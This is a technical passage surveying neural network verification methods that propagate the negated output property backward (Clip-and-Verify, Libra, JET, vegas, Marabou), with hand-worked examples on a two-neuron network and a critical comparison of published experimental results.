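The α,β-CROWN team has since found a way to use the output property that takes less computation. To check a subproblem, the verifier computes a linear function of the inputs that lies below the output f. If this function is positive on the whole subproblem, the property holds there. If not, the verifier used to discard the function and split the subproblem again. In Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues keep the function as a constraint. A counterexample has f(x) ≤ 0, so the linear function must also be zero or negative there, and this constraint excludes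 part of the input box.

Zhou and colleagues use the constraint in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box by isolating one variable and bounding the others. Complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual neurons by optimising a single multiplier. Both also apply to the linear constraints on the inputs that case splits produce. The method needs no LP solver, and the constraints come from work the verifier has already done.

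On the two-neuron network, the forward pass gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so a violation y ≥ 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. Within this smaller box, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is at least −0.5, the same bound as INVPROP's first sweep. On deeper networks, INVPROP can find tighter bounds because it chooses new slopes α for each neuron it bounds, while clipping uses one fixed relaxation of the output for all of them.

### Exact backward analysis in a fairness verifier

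*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) checks whether a classifier's answer can change when only a sensitive input, such as age, changes. This compares two inputs, so there is no single negated output property to start from. The paper's tool, Libra, instead runs a backward analysis from each class to find the inputs that could lead to it.

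The backward analysis represents sets of values as polyhedra, regions described by linear inequalities. It starts with the condition that class j has the highest score and replaces each neuron with its weighted sum of the previous layer's values. At an unknown ReLU, it follows both phases and keeps a separate polyhedron for each. At the input layer, the polyhedra together describe the exact region that leads to class j. Libra then removes the sensitive input from the description of each class's region. If the resulting regions of two classes overlap, two people who differ only in the sensitive input can receive different answers.

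Following both phases at every ReLU would take far too long, so Libra first runs a fast forward analysis. This analysis splits the input space along the non-sensitive inputs until each part has at most U unstable ReLUs, where U is a chosen limit. The backward analysis then follows both phases only for the unstable ReLUs. The order is reversed in vegas, where the backward pass fixes phases for the next forward pass.

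Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-approval network that has four hidden neurons. With U = 2, the forward analysis divides the input space into three parts. It sets one aside because that part still has too many unstable ReLUs and has reached the minimum size. The backward analysis proves the network fair on one of the other two parts. On the other, it finds a range of credit amounts, covering 21% of the input space, in which the answer depends on age.

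In their main experiment, they trained networks with 20 hidden neurons on German credit data. To make some of the training data biased, they gave bad scores to some older applicants who had asked for more than 1,000 euros. For those larger amounts, Libra's analysis showed that the biased networks' decisions depended on age in a median of 23% of the input space, against about 7% for networks trained on fair data. The median analysis time ranged from 5 to 97 minutes, depending on the training data and the forward method, and the slowest analysis took almost 17 hours. Exact analysis is therefore practical for networks of this size, which are tiny compared with the 167,000-neuron detector.

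### Interval constraint solvers

Like Marabou's preprocessor, a constraint solver stores a range for every variable and uses each constraint, including the negated output property, to tighten the ranges of all the variables in it. It therefore needs no separate backward pass.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, which Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes such a solver, JET. It runs on a GPU and searches by repeatedly halving input ranges. At each node of the search, it repeats the propagation and tests the midpoint of the box as a possible counterexample. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding errors cannot remove a real solution. DeepSRGR ignores floating-point errors because sound LP solving did not scale in the experiments.

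Intervals don't capture the fact that two neurons share an input, which can make the propagation very slow. On the two-neuron network, the query y ≥ 2.5 takes only a few rounds. For y ≥ 2.01, each round lowers the upper limits of z₁ and z₂ by just 0.01, so it takes about a hundred rounds to reach the contradiction. An LP finds it in one step once both ReLUs are known to be active.

JET also breaks every weighted sum into operations on three variables at a time, which suits the GPU but adds many variables. Tsao and Talbot suspect that JET timed out on larger networks because of these extra variables and the imprecision of intervals.

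JET was tested on nine queries from the 2025 competition's SAT-ReLU benchmark, with a five-minute limit and the other tools' counterexample search switched off. It solved two, both SAT, and gave no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN wrongly answered UNSAT for both of those queries on a CPU and for one of them on a GPU. Marabou solved six, all SAT. Since JET proved no query UNSAT, the test doesn't show how much its backward propagation contributes to proofs.

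## Which queries gain, and which ReLU phases can be fixed?

All these methods use the negated output property, but on many queries it adds nothing to what forward-only bounds prove. No published experiment seems to separate the queries that gain from the rest, so the answer below is mostly derived by hand on the two-neuron network, with experimental evidence where it exists. In that network, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂.

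### Adding the constraint without new hidden bounds

If the bounds on the hidden neurons are fixed, a forward-only LP and the same LP with the violation y ≥ c added prove the property y < c on exactly the same queries. Let P be the set of points that satisfy the input constraints, the affine equations and the triangle relaxations built from those bounds, and let U be the largest value of y in P. The forward-only LP proves the property when U < c. The LP with the violation added proves it when no point of P satisfies y ≥ c, which also means U < c.

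In the two-neuron network, U is 3. If we add y ≥ 2.5, the LP still has solutions, such as x = (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.25, although both actual post-activation values at that input are 1.

Any gain must therefore come from recomputing the hidden bounds under the output constraint. The new bounds shrink triangles or fix phases, which removes points from P and can bring U below c. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations instead compute the hidden bounds once at the start, keep them fixed, and focus on the final layer.

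The equivalence is between the same LP with and without the output constraint. DeepPoly is weaker than the LP, so an LP with the constraint can prove properties that DeepPoly misses, but the same LP without the constraint proves them too. For example, DeepPoly misses y ≥ 0 for the earlier network that computes y = |x|, but the whole-network LP proves it without assuming any violation.

The equivalence also needs the violation to be a single linear constraint. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are separate outputs and a violation requires both a₁ ≥ 1.6 and a₂ ≥ 1.6. Each output can reach 2 in P, so separate forward bounds exclude neither condition. An LP with both constraints is infeasible, because they require a₁ + a₂ ≥ 3.2 and the sum is at most 3 in P. A forward method could find the same proof only by bounding the sum, and in general it would need a suitable weight for each output. The multipliers γ in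 INVPROP are such weights.

### Moving the threshold

The property y < c becomes easier to prove as c grows. The table shows which method first succeeds on the two-neuron network:

| Threshold | Intervals (y ≤ 4) | Triangles (y ≤ 3) | Backward step with the ReLU rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c > 4 | proof | proof | not needed | UNSAT |
| 3 < c ≤ 4 | no proof | proof | not needed | UNSAT |
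| 2 < c ≤ 3 | no proof | no proof | both ReLUs active, proof | UNSAT |
| c ≤ 2 | no proof | no proof | no phase fixed | SAT |

In the third row, a₂ ≤ 2 implies a₁ ≥ c − 2 > 0, and a₁ ≤ 2 likewise implies a₂ ≥ c − 2 > 0. Both ReLUs are therefore active, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is below c.

Backward analysis thus helps when the violation is impossible but forward bounds are too loose to prove it. Wu and colleagues found a similar range when choosing test queries for Decima, where they could vary how far a dishonest user may inflate a job's figures. Forward analysis alone proved most properties for inflation factors below 1.5, while abstract interpretation usually failed without an exact solver for factors above 8. They picked 8 to test the forward-backward analysis by itself.

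When c lies between 0 and 2, no sound method can fix either phase. The inputs (c − 1, −1) and (1, 1) are both counterexamples. At the first, z₁ is c − 2, so ReLU 1 is inactive, and at the second, z₁ is 2, so ReLU 1 is active. The same holds for ReLU 2 by symmetry.

At the boundary c = 2, every counterexample has x₁ = 1, so z₁ = 1 + x₂ ≥ 0 and ReLU 1 can be treated as active. The backward step gives only a₁ ≥ 0, which adds no information. A whole-network LP that rebuilds its triangle relaxations after every round gives z₁ ≥ −1, then −0.5, then −0.25, and the bound keeps halving without reaching 0.

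Backward analysis can fix a ReLU's phase even when the query is SAT. If the output is instead y = 2a₁ + a₂ and the query is y ≥ 3, the input (1, 1) gives y = 4, so the query is SAT. Since a₂ ≤ 2, every counterexample has a₁ ≥ 0.5, so ReLU 1 is active in all of them. ReLU 2 stays unstable because the counterexamples (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 1) put it in different phases. The search now has one ReLU to split on instead of two.

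### When a ReLU must be active

The output is y = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b. For a positive weight wᵢ, the earlier rule that isolates one term gives a positive lower bound on aᵢ exactly when c > b + Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is again the largest possible sum of the other terms. The ReLU must therefore be active if the output cannot reach c when aᵢ = 0.

Equivalently, the ReLU's largest contribution, wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the upper bound on aᵢ, must exceed the gap g = M − c between the interval upper bound M on y and the violation threshold c. In the two-neuron network, each contribution is at most 2 and M is 4, so c must be above 2.

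For the last hidden layer and a single output constraint, solving LPs over the later layers gives no tighter bounds on the post-activation values than this rule. Such an LP contains only a separate range for each value and one linear constraint, and the rule already solves that problem exactly. LPs start to help one layer further back, or when several output constraints apply at once.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Finding every phase that all counterexamples share would be as hard as answering the query. If the query is UNSAT, it has no counterexamples, so every ReLU is both active and inactive on all of them. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) makes a related point about ordinary stability. Adding a ReLU after the output turns a verification question into a question about that ReLU's phase.

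### Why inactive phases are harder

For a plain ReLU, an output property that makes a hidden neuron's output small only weakly constrains the neuron's input. More precisely, in a feed-forward network, an LP over the later layers can never push the upper bound of an unstable ReLU's input strictly below zero.

To see this, take any feasible point of the LP, with input zᵢ and output aᵢ for the neuron in question. Replace zᵢ by aᵢ and leave everything else alone. The new point satisfies all the constraints:

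- aᵢ lies between 0 and u, so the new input is within its bounds.
- The inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z hold, the second with equality.
- The triangle's upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it is never below the line a = z in this range.
- No other constraint contains zᵢ, because the LP leaves out the layers that compute it.

The largest feasible zᵢ is therefore at least the largest feasible aᵢ. Since aᵢ ≥ zᵢ, the two maxima are equal, and neither can be negative.

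The LP can prove the neuron inactive only if every feasible point has aᵢ = 0. This does happen. If a later neuron computes −2aᵢ and a violation requires that neuron to be at least 0, then aᵢ must be 0. But when many terms contribute to the output, it takes a coincidence. For a negatively weighted neuron in the last hidden layer, the rule gives

aᵢ ≤ (b + Sᵢ − c)/|wᵢ|.

If aᵢ can be 0, then b + Sᵢ = M, so the bound is g/|wᵢ|. This bound is 0 only when c = M. A larger c makes the query UNSAT, and a smaller c leaves the neuron unstable. A backward pass that uses LPs over the later layers will therefore mostly find active ReLUs or a contradiction.

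After the backward pass fixes some ReLUs as active, a forward pass can use them to fix later ReLUs as inactive. Suppose the next hidden layer of the two-neuron network also contains a neuron v = 0.3 − a₁. With a₁ in [0, 2], v has the range [−1.7, 0.3] and is unstable. Once the backward pass has shown that a₁ ≥ 0.5, the next forward pass gives v ≤ −0.2, so v is inactive. The backward pass could not have found this, because it processes v's layer before it reaches a₁.

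A whole-network LP can also prove an inactive phase directly, because its constraints connect zᵢ to the inputs. For example, the two-neuron network could have a third hidden neuron, z₃ = 0.4 − x₁, whose output feeds another part of the network. Its forward range is [−0.6, 1.4]. The triangles give y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≥ 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5 and therefore z₃ ≤ −0.1. The argument about replacing zᵢ also fails if a skip connection carries zᵢ past its ReLU, and it can fail if the LP contains the multi-neuron bounds of Shmuel and Katz, since those involve zᵢ directly.

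Leaky ReLUs do not have this asymmetry, because a negative upper bound on the output fixes the inactive phase. Decima and the two digit classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested all use Leaky ReLUs, so their results do not show how often backward analysis fixes the phase of an ordinary ReLU.

### Later-layers LPs against whole-network LPs

The later-layers LP ignores that z₁ and z₂ share their inputs. The table shows the effect of this omission on the two-neuron network when the verifier uses only triangles, without the exact ReLU rule. In each round, the verifier bounds z₁ and z₂, then rebuilds their triangles.

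| Query | Later-layers LP: rounds until both phases are fixed | Whole-network LP: round in which it becomes infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2.9 | 2 | 2 |
| y ≥ 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| y ≥ 2.1 | 14 | 5 |
| y ≥ 2.01 | 139 | 8 |

At c = 2.5 the whole-network LP raises both lower bounds to −0.5 in the first round. The rebuilt upper lines, a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, then give

y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

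This is below 2.5, so the second round has no feasible point. By the equivalence above, a forward-only LP with these new triangles would lead to the same conclusion.

The later-layers LP fixes both ReLU phases in round three but cannot finish the proof. With both ReLUs active, its constraints are z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5 and zᵢ ≤ 2 for each i. The point z₁ = z₂ = 1.25 satisfies them, and more rounds won't rule it out. The proof also needs z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which has to come from a forward pass.

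With the exact ReLU rule, one backward step fixes both phases on all four queries, so in this network the rule matters more than the choice of LP.

### Wide layers

That advantage of the ReLU rule depends on the layer having only two neurons. If we duplicate both, so that four hidden neurons compute z₁, z₁, z₂ and z₂, and give each an output weight of ½, the network computes the same function and M is still 4. But each neuron now contributes at most 1, so the rule needs c > 3, and above 3 the triangles already prove the property. For c between 2 and 3, the backward step no longer fixes any phases. The later-layers LP doesn't either, since the other three neurons can reach a total of 3 without the fourth.

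The whole-network LP is unaffected. All four neurons depend on the same two inputs, so the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 still holds. At c = 2.5, the LP still gives z₁ ≥ −0.5 and becomes infeasible in the second round.

If n neurons contribute equally to the output, the rule works only when c lies in the top 1/n of the range from b to M. With 100 neurons, that is the top 1%. Neurons in real layers contribute unequally, so the rule may still work for a few neurons with large weights.

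### Deep networks

Each further step back divides the gap by a weight. Suppose the rule has given aᵢ ≥ uᵢ − g/wᵢ with a positive right-hand side. Then ReLU i is active, and the same lower bound holds for its input, whose interval maximum is uᵢ. The gap at that neuron is g/wᵢ. A neuron j in the layer before, feeding ReLU i with a positive weight v, must be active if

v·wᵢ·uⱼ > g.

To tighten the bounds on neuron j, a single path from j to the output must be able to contribute more than the original gap. If the path goes through a ReLU for which the verifier has only an upper bound on the output, the gap also grows by the distance from 0 to that ReLU's lowest input. Bounds propagate backward well only through ReLUs already known to be active.

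Deep networks need backward analysis because their forward bounds are very loose, but that looseness also makes g large and the rule weak. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report gains on a 140-layer network. They do not test why, but Decima has several features that the derivation favours. The part that scores a stage has layers of only 32, 16, 8 and 1 neurons, its Leaky ReLUs pass bounds back in both phases, and requiring one stage to outscore all stages of the other jobs gives a conjunction of constraints. A wide image classifier with plain ReLUs and one constraint per wrong label has none of these features.

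The output constraint can also be too weak to exclude any inputs. If every input in the region already satisfies y ≥ c, output-conditioned bounds cannot be tighter than exact forward bounds.

### Violations with several alternatives

An LP cannot express a violation with several alternatives, and replacing them with the smallest convex set that contains them all may not tighten any bounds. In the two-neuron network, suppose a violation is y ≥ 2.5 or y ≤ −0.5. Each alternative is easy to refute on its own, but the smallest convex set containing both is the whole real line, so adding it as a constraint changes nothing. If a verifier analyses the alternatives separately and then runs one search for all of them, it can keep only the fixed phases shared by every alternative it has not refuted.

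Requiring a counterexample to violate every condition of a property, when violating one is enough, can produce a wrong proof. Zhou and colleagues write a property with several conditions as f₁ ≥ 0, f₂ ≥ 0 and so on, and describe applying the constraints from all of them jointly. A counterexample to such a property need violate only one condition. For example, suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1], with f₁ = x + 0.5 and f₂ = 0.5 − x. The first condition fails when x < −0.5 and the second when x > 0.5. No x violates both, so intersecting the violations would wrongly suggest that the property holds. Joint use is valid when a violation must break every condition. Otherwise each condition needs its own copy of the input box, which the implementation may well keep.

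### What the measurements say about phases

There seems to be no published count of the phases that the same method fixes with and without the output constraint. The closest figures come from tests by Yang and colleagues, in which DeepSRGR settled some of the ReLUs that DeepPoly left unstable. For the wrong label with the most settled ReLUs, the share settled ranged from 23% to 93%. DeepSRGR settled 38 of 51 for one image on the smallest network, and 271 of 683 on a network with six layers of 200 neurons.

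These counts depend strongly on the label. For those two images, the averages over all wrong labels were 48% and 20%, compared with 75% and 40% for the best label. A verifier that treated all labels together could keep only the phases common to all of them.

The counts also mix two effects, because DeepSRGR replaces DeepPoly with a whole-network LP and adds the violation at the same time. Some of these ReLUs would probably have become stable with the LP alone. Yang and colleagues also don't separate active phases from inactive ones, so their figures can't be used to test the asymmetry derived above.

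With more rounds on the failed queries, DeepSRGR excluded 13 more regions, in which it had fixed an average of 102.8 phases. In the 13 regions it still could not exclude after 50 rounds, the average was 8.54. The two-neuron network shows the same jump, with both phases fixed just above c = 2 and neither fixed below it. But the higher count may partly result from the proof succeeding. On average, 47.4% of the phases in the excluded regions changed in the last round, when the region was about to become empty and all its bounds were tightening.

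The other studies measure different things. Kotha and colleagues report that repeated sweeps shrank the total width of the ranges in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude on a control problem, but they don't count fixed phases. Zhou and colleagues count subproblems, and Shmuel and Katz count solved queries. Wu and colleagues give no totals for the phases that vegas fixed.

Any such count would apply only to its own query. For this reason, *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, which is about removing stable ReLUs from a network, uses only bounds from the linear relaxation of the ReLUs.

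## How many more queries does it settle, and at what cost?

Two studies compared how many queries a verifier settles with and without a backward pass. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested vegas on the Decima scheduler and two digit classifiers, and it settled many more queries with the backward pass. In May 2026, Shmuel and Katz tested Marabou on the same two classifiers and four others. Marabou settled slightly fewer queries with the backward pass, and improved only when they added multi-neuron bounds.

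### Scheduler queries with an exact search

Each scheduler query tests whether a user can get a job scheduled next by overstating its work. In the first experiment, the user could inflate the duration and the number of tasks of the job's waiting stages by up to 20 times. Wu and colleagues trained the Decima scheduler themselves with its published code. To find steps at which it might be easy to manipulate, they ran it on sets of 5 and 10 jobs and kept the steps at which the two highest-ranked jobs had similar scores. They then assigned the second job to the dishonest user.

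This produced 66 queries with 5 jobs and 232 with 10. The networks have 140 layers, with a median of 5,845 Leaky ReLUs for 5 jobs and 10,997 for 10. Each query had 32 processor threads, 128 GB of memory and up to one hour to run.

The experiment compares three configurations, and each sends the queries it cannot prove to Gurobi for an exact search. "Forward only" is a single DeepPoly pass. "One round" is a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. "Repeated rounds" continues until a round fixes no new phase. According to Wu and colleagues, the forward-only configuration is equivalent to the best complete setting of ERAN, an earlier verifier built around DeepPoly. They did not run other verifiers because none could handle Decima's architecture without a lot of extra programming.

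| | Forward only | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs: solved, of 66 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| 10 jobs: solved, of 232 | 207 | 224 | 226 |
| 5 jobs: average time on solved queries | 1,259 s | 677 s | 777 s |
| 10 jobs: average time on solved queries | 221 s | 206 s | 324 s |

One round solved 77% more of the 5-job queries than forward-only analysis, but only 8% more of the 10-job queries. Much of the difference comes from how many queries forward-only analysis had left unsolved, which was 40 of the 5-job queries and 25 of the 10-job queries. One round cut those failures to 20 and 8. The smaller networks were harder, so the number of Leaky ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty here. Wu and colleagues do not explain why the smaller networks were harder.

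The average times are not directly comparable, because each covers only the queries that its configuration solved. On the 10-job queries, repeating the rounds added about 27,000 seconds to the total time and solved two more queries. Those two can account for at most 7,200 seconds of the increase. If repeated rounds solved everything that one round did, the other 224 queries took about 90 seconds longer on average.

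If every unsolved query counts as a full hour, all three configurations can be compared on the same 298 queries. The average time is 1,048 seconds for forward-only analysis, 598 for one round and 652 for repeated rounds. Repeated rounds are slightly faster than one round on the 5-job queries and slower on the 10-job ones.

The best configuration also depends on the time limit. Forward-only analysis is faster on some easy queries, and the backward pass shows a clear benefit once the limit exceeds about 100 seconds. Repeated rounds overtake a single round at about 1,000 seconds. Wu and colleagues then reran the 23 queries that were still unsolved with a two-hour limit. One round solved one of them, and repeated rounds solved four. They recommend repeated rounds when computing resources are not a concern, but repeated rounds solved just five more queries than one round in the main experiment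 and three more in the rerun. Small changes to the input can greatly change the running time of a search like Gurobi's, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

Nearly all the solved queries were UNSAT. The exact split is uncertain because the paper reports 257 properties proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown, which adds up to 305 queries instead of 298. The counterexamples show that a user can sometimes gain by lying to Decima. The paper doesn't separate SAT from UNSAT answers for each configuration, so it is unclear whether the tighter bounds also helped Gurobi find counterexamples.

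Wu and colleagues tested the method that verifies a group of stages in one run, using the 92 queries in which the dishonest user had at least four stages that could be scheduled next. It solved 85 queries, compared with 84 when vegas checked the stages one by one. The method mainly saved time. On the 10-job queries, where both approaches solved all 66, the average time fell from 501 to 243 seconds. Two queries did not get faster, because the shared runs kept failing and vegas had to check most stages individually.

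Wu and colleagues also verified properties of five scheduling decisions in a row. Those experiments compare ways of encoding the sequence of decisions and always use the backward pass, so they do not measure its effect.

### The analysis without a search

A backward pass can prove a property by itself or only make Gurobi's search easier. To isolate the first effect, Wu and colleagues reran the three configurations without Gurobi, so any query that the analysis did not prove ended as unknown.

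They used the same scheduler states but lowered the inflation factor from 20 to 8. They also added robustness queries on two digit classifiers with Leaky ReLUs, one with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and one with eight. Both classifiers were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. They tested each classifier on the first 100 test images it classified correctly, with ε = 0.02 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

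| Queries | Forward only | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, 5 jobs (66) | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Scheduler, 10 jobs (232) | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| Digits, 5 × 100 (100) | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| Digits, 8 × 100 (100) | 24 | 43 | 46 |

On the scheduler, the totals are 0, 105 and 119 of 298 queries. On the digits, they are 55, 95 and 102 of 200, so repeated rounds proved 85% more queries than forward-only analysis.

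The zeros in the table are due in large part to the inflation factor. Wu and colleagues chose 8 to suit this test, and the gap would have been narrower with a factor below 1.5, where forward analysis alone proves most properties. The 119 proofs are still valid, and none needed a case split. Wu and colleagues give no such reason for their choice of ε on the digits, so the digit results probably reflect the average gain more fairly.

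On the digit classifiers, an average proof took 1 to 1.5 seconds with forward analysis and 1.4 to 3.8 seconds with a backward pass, using 32 threads. On the scheduler, the average was 12 to 18 seconds for 5 jobs and 38 to 51 seconds for 10. The paper doesn't report the time spent on failed attempts. When a search follows a failed attempt, the backward pass saves time overall only if it shortens the search by more than the time it added.

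We can't subtract one scheduler experiment's results from the other's because they use different inflation factors. But since the analysis alone usually fails at a factor of 20, most of the 42 extra queries solved with repeated rounds in the first experiment probably came from Gurobi searching with tighter bounds.

### The same analysis inside Marabou

Shmuel and Katz replaced only Marabou's first bound analysis and kept DeepPoly after every case split. Each query ran on a dual-core machine with 4 GB of memory, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds (just under four hours).

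Of their 344 robustness queries, 200 use both digit classifiers from the vegas study, with one query per image. The other four networks have 36 queries each, all on the first image of the MNIST test set, at ε = 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Each of these networks therefore has nine queries per value of ε, presumably one for each wrong digit. So 144 of the 344 queries use the same image, and their outcomes are unlikely to be independent.

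The main comparison is between DeepPoly and the full procedure, which combines multi-neuron bounds with forward and backward LPs. An appendix adds a run that starts with the repeated forward-backward analysis of Wu and colleagues, without multi-neuron bounds. The table shows how many queries each version solved.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Forward-backward alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
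| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 |

(The paper's text gives 156 instead of 174 as DeepPoly's total on the first four networks. The rows add up to 174, which also fits the 40% improvement that the text reports.)

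Forward-backward analysis alone gained one query and lost nine, and it took slightly longer. On the two classifiers from the vegas study, it solved as many queries as DeepPoly, but the average time rose from 129 to 137 seconds on the smaller network and from 501 to 530 on the larger.

The nine lost queries may mean little. They all come from the network with sign and max functions, where forward-backward analysis solved nine queries in an average of 2 seconds and DeepPoly solved 18 in an average of 6,742 seconds. If DeepPoly also solved nine of them almost at once, the other nine averaged about 13,500 seconds, which is within 5% of the time limit. A slightly slower search would then have timed out on all nine. Shmuel and Katz don't discuss this loss.

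One possible reason for the missing gain is that Marabou's preprocessor already propagates the output property back to the hidden neurons, so the LPs can tighten the bounds less.

But the result on the 8 × 100 network is hard to reconcile with the vegas study, in which repeated rounds of analysis proved 46 of 100 properties without any search, in under four seconds each. Marabou began with what should be the same analysis, then searched for up to four hours, and settled only 33. If the queries were identical, it should have settled at least those 46. The lower number of processor cores cannot explain the gap, because work that takes a few seconds on 32 threads takes only a few minutes on one.

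The two sets of images differ slightly, since Shmuel and Katz took the first 100 test images without mentioning whether the network classified them correctly. The form of the property could matter more. A query that covers a whole image can fail in nine ways. In the single-output form that Shmuel and Katz assume, the output would be a maximum over nine differences, and relaxing that maximum could remove most of the information that a backward pass needs. This is a guess, because they do not describe how they rewrote these queries. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the run is only weak evidence that backward analysis is useless inside Marabou.

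### What the multi-neuron bounds add

The full procedure solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly. Of these, 65 came from the 8 × 100 network and 19 from the network with bilinear and softmax functions, so the 49% improvement that Shmuel and Katz report depends heavily on two of the six networks.

The LPs alone did not produce this gain, but they may still be necessary for it, as on the two-neuron network, where the multi-neuron bound proved the property through a later-layers LP. A run with multi-neuron bounds and only forward LPs, or with the output property left out of the LPs, would separate the contributions, but Shmuel and Katz report neither.

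They did test how much the choice of neurons matters, by picking neurons at random instead of by score. The random version solved 273 queries. It matched the full procedure on four networks but solved only 9 and 10 queries on the other two. One of those two networks combines ReLUs with sign and max functions, and the other combines them with bilinear and softmax functions. Forward-backward analysis alone solved the same number of queries on both, so multi-neuron bounds on badly chosen neurons seem to add nothing to the LPs there.

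The results on the 8 × 100 network are very different. Choosing neurons at random raised the number of solved queries from 33 to 98, the same number as choosing them by score. Even a single round of the full procedure, which adds bounds on at most three of the network's 800 hidden neurons, solved 97. So few bounds probably don't explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from optimising the slopes of the lower lines, which the procedure also does before its final LPs, but no run tests that step separately.

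Most of the benefit came in the first round, as it did for vegas. The procedure solved 298 queries in an average of 451 seconds with a limit of one round, and 301 in an average of 619 seconds with a limit of ten. If every unsolved query counts as the full 14,100 seconds, the averages are almost equal, at 2,277 seconds per query for one round and 2,305 for ten.

Adding far more multi-neuron bounds reduced the number of queries solved overall. A version that built them for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because the bounds took too long to compute. It did solve all 36 queries on the network with bilinear and softmax functions, where the full procedure solved 29, but it took 6,485 seconds on average.

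### The cost on easy queries

On five of the six networks, all but the one with sigmoid functions, Shmuel and Katz found several dozen easy queries that Marabou solved faster with DeepPoly alone. The extra analysis takes time, and when the search can settle a query quickly, the analysis can't save enough time to make up for it.

The paper shows this slowdown in plots of solved queries against time but doesn't quantify it, and the average times don't measure it reliably. On the 14 × 28 network, the average rose from 16 seconds with DeepPoly to 1,321 with the full procedure, but the full procedure also solved three more queries. If those three took about 12,600 seconds each, they would explain the whole increase, and the other 26 could have been as fast as before.

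The averages can also mislead in the full procedure's favor. Over all six networks, it averaged 619 seconds per solved query against DeepPoly's 751, which is 17% faster. However, DeepPoly spent 80% of its time on solved queries on 18 of them, all from the network with sign and max functions. Without that network, DeepPoly averages 164 seconds and the full procedure 268, as one would expect because the full procedure also solves harder queries.

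### No measurement in the Marabou 2.0 paper

The forward-backward analysis has been part of Marabou 2.0 since its release, but Wu and colleagues do not measure its effect in their paper on the tool. They compare version 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. They ran it without an external solver, which the backward analysis needs, so the analysis cannot have contributed to these speedups.

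The appendices don't compare runs with and without backward analysis either. They list the constraints that Marabou supports, the number of instances each tool solved in the 2023 competition (594 for Marabou, 721 for α,β-CROWN), and the running times on individual benchmarks.

The closest thing to a measurement in Marabou for networks with plain ReLUs in most layers is Shmuel and Katz's result on the network with sign and max functions. Four of that network's six hidden layers use ReLUs. Forward-backward analysis solved 9 queries on it, and DeepPoly solved 18.

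### Networks, baselines and hardware

Every query in the vegas study is on a Leaky ReLU network, as are 236 of the 344 in the Marabou study. This probably favours backward analysis, which can fix inactive phases much more easily for Leaky ReLUs than for plain ones. Neither study includes a network that uses only plain ReLUs, the type most verification work considers.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Wu and colleagues trained one scheduler and chose difficult moments for it. All other queries in both studies are about MNIST classifiers with at most 800 hidden neurons. The scheduler networks are much larger, but their layers are narrow, which helps a backward pass.

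Both studies use DeepPoly as the forward-only baseline. Their gains may be smaller when compared with a forward method that optimises the slopes of its lower lines, such as α-CROWN.

A better control would also help explain the gains in vegas. Its backward pass adds both LPs and the negated output property to a method that used neither. Running the same LPs without the property would show how much each contributes and would need no new algorithm.

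The two studies also allowed different amounts of compute per query, up to 32 thread-hours in the vegas study and less than 8 core-hours in the Marabou study. Both solved their LPs with Gurobi on CPUs. A backward pass on a scheduler network takes tens of seconds, and a verifier that computes forward bounds on a GPU can process many case splits in that time. The 100-second crossover in the vegas study therefore applies only to the setup Wu and colleagues tested, which was DeepPoly and Gurobi with 32 threads.
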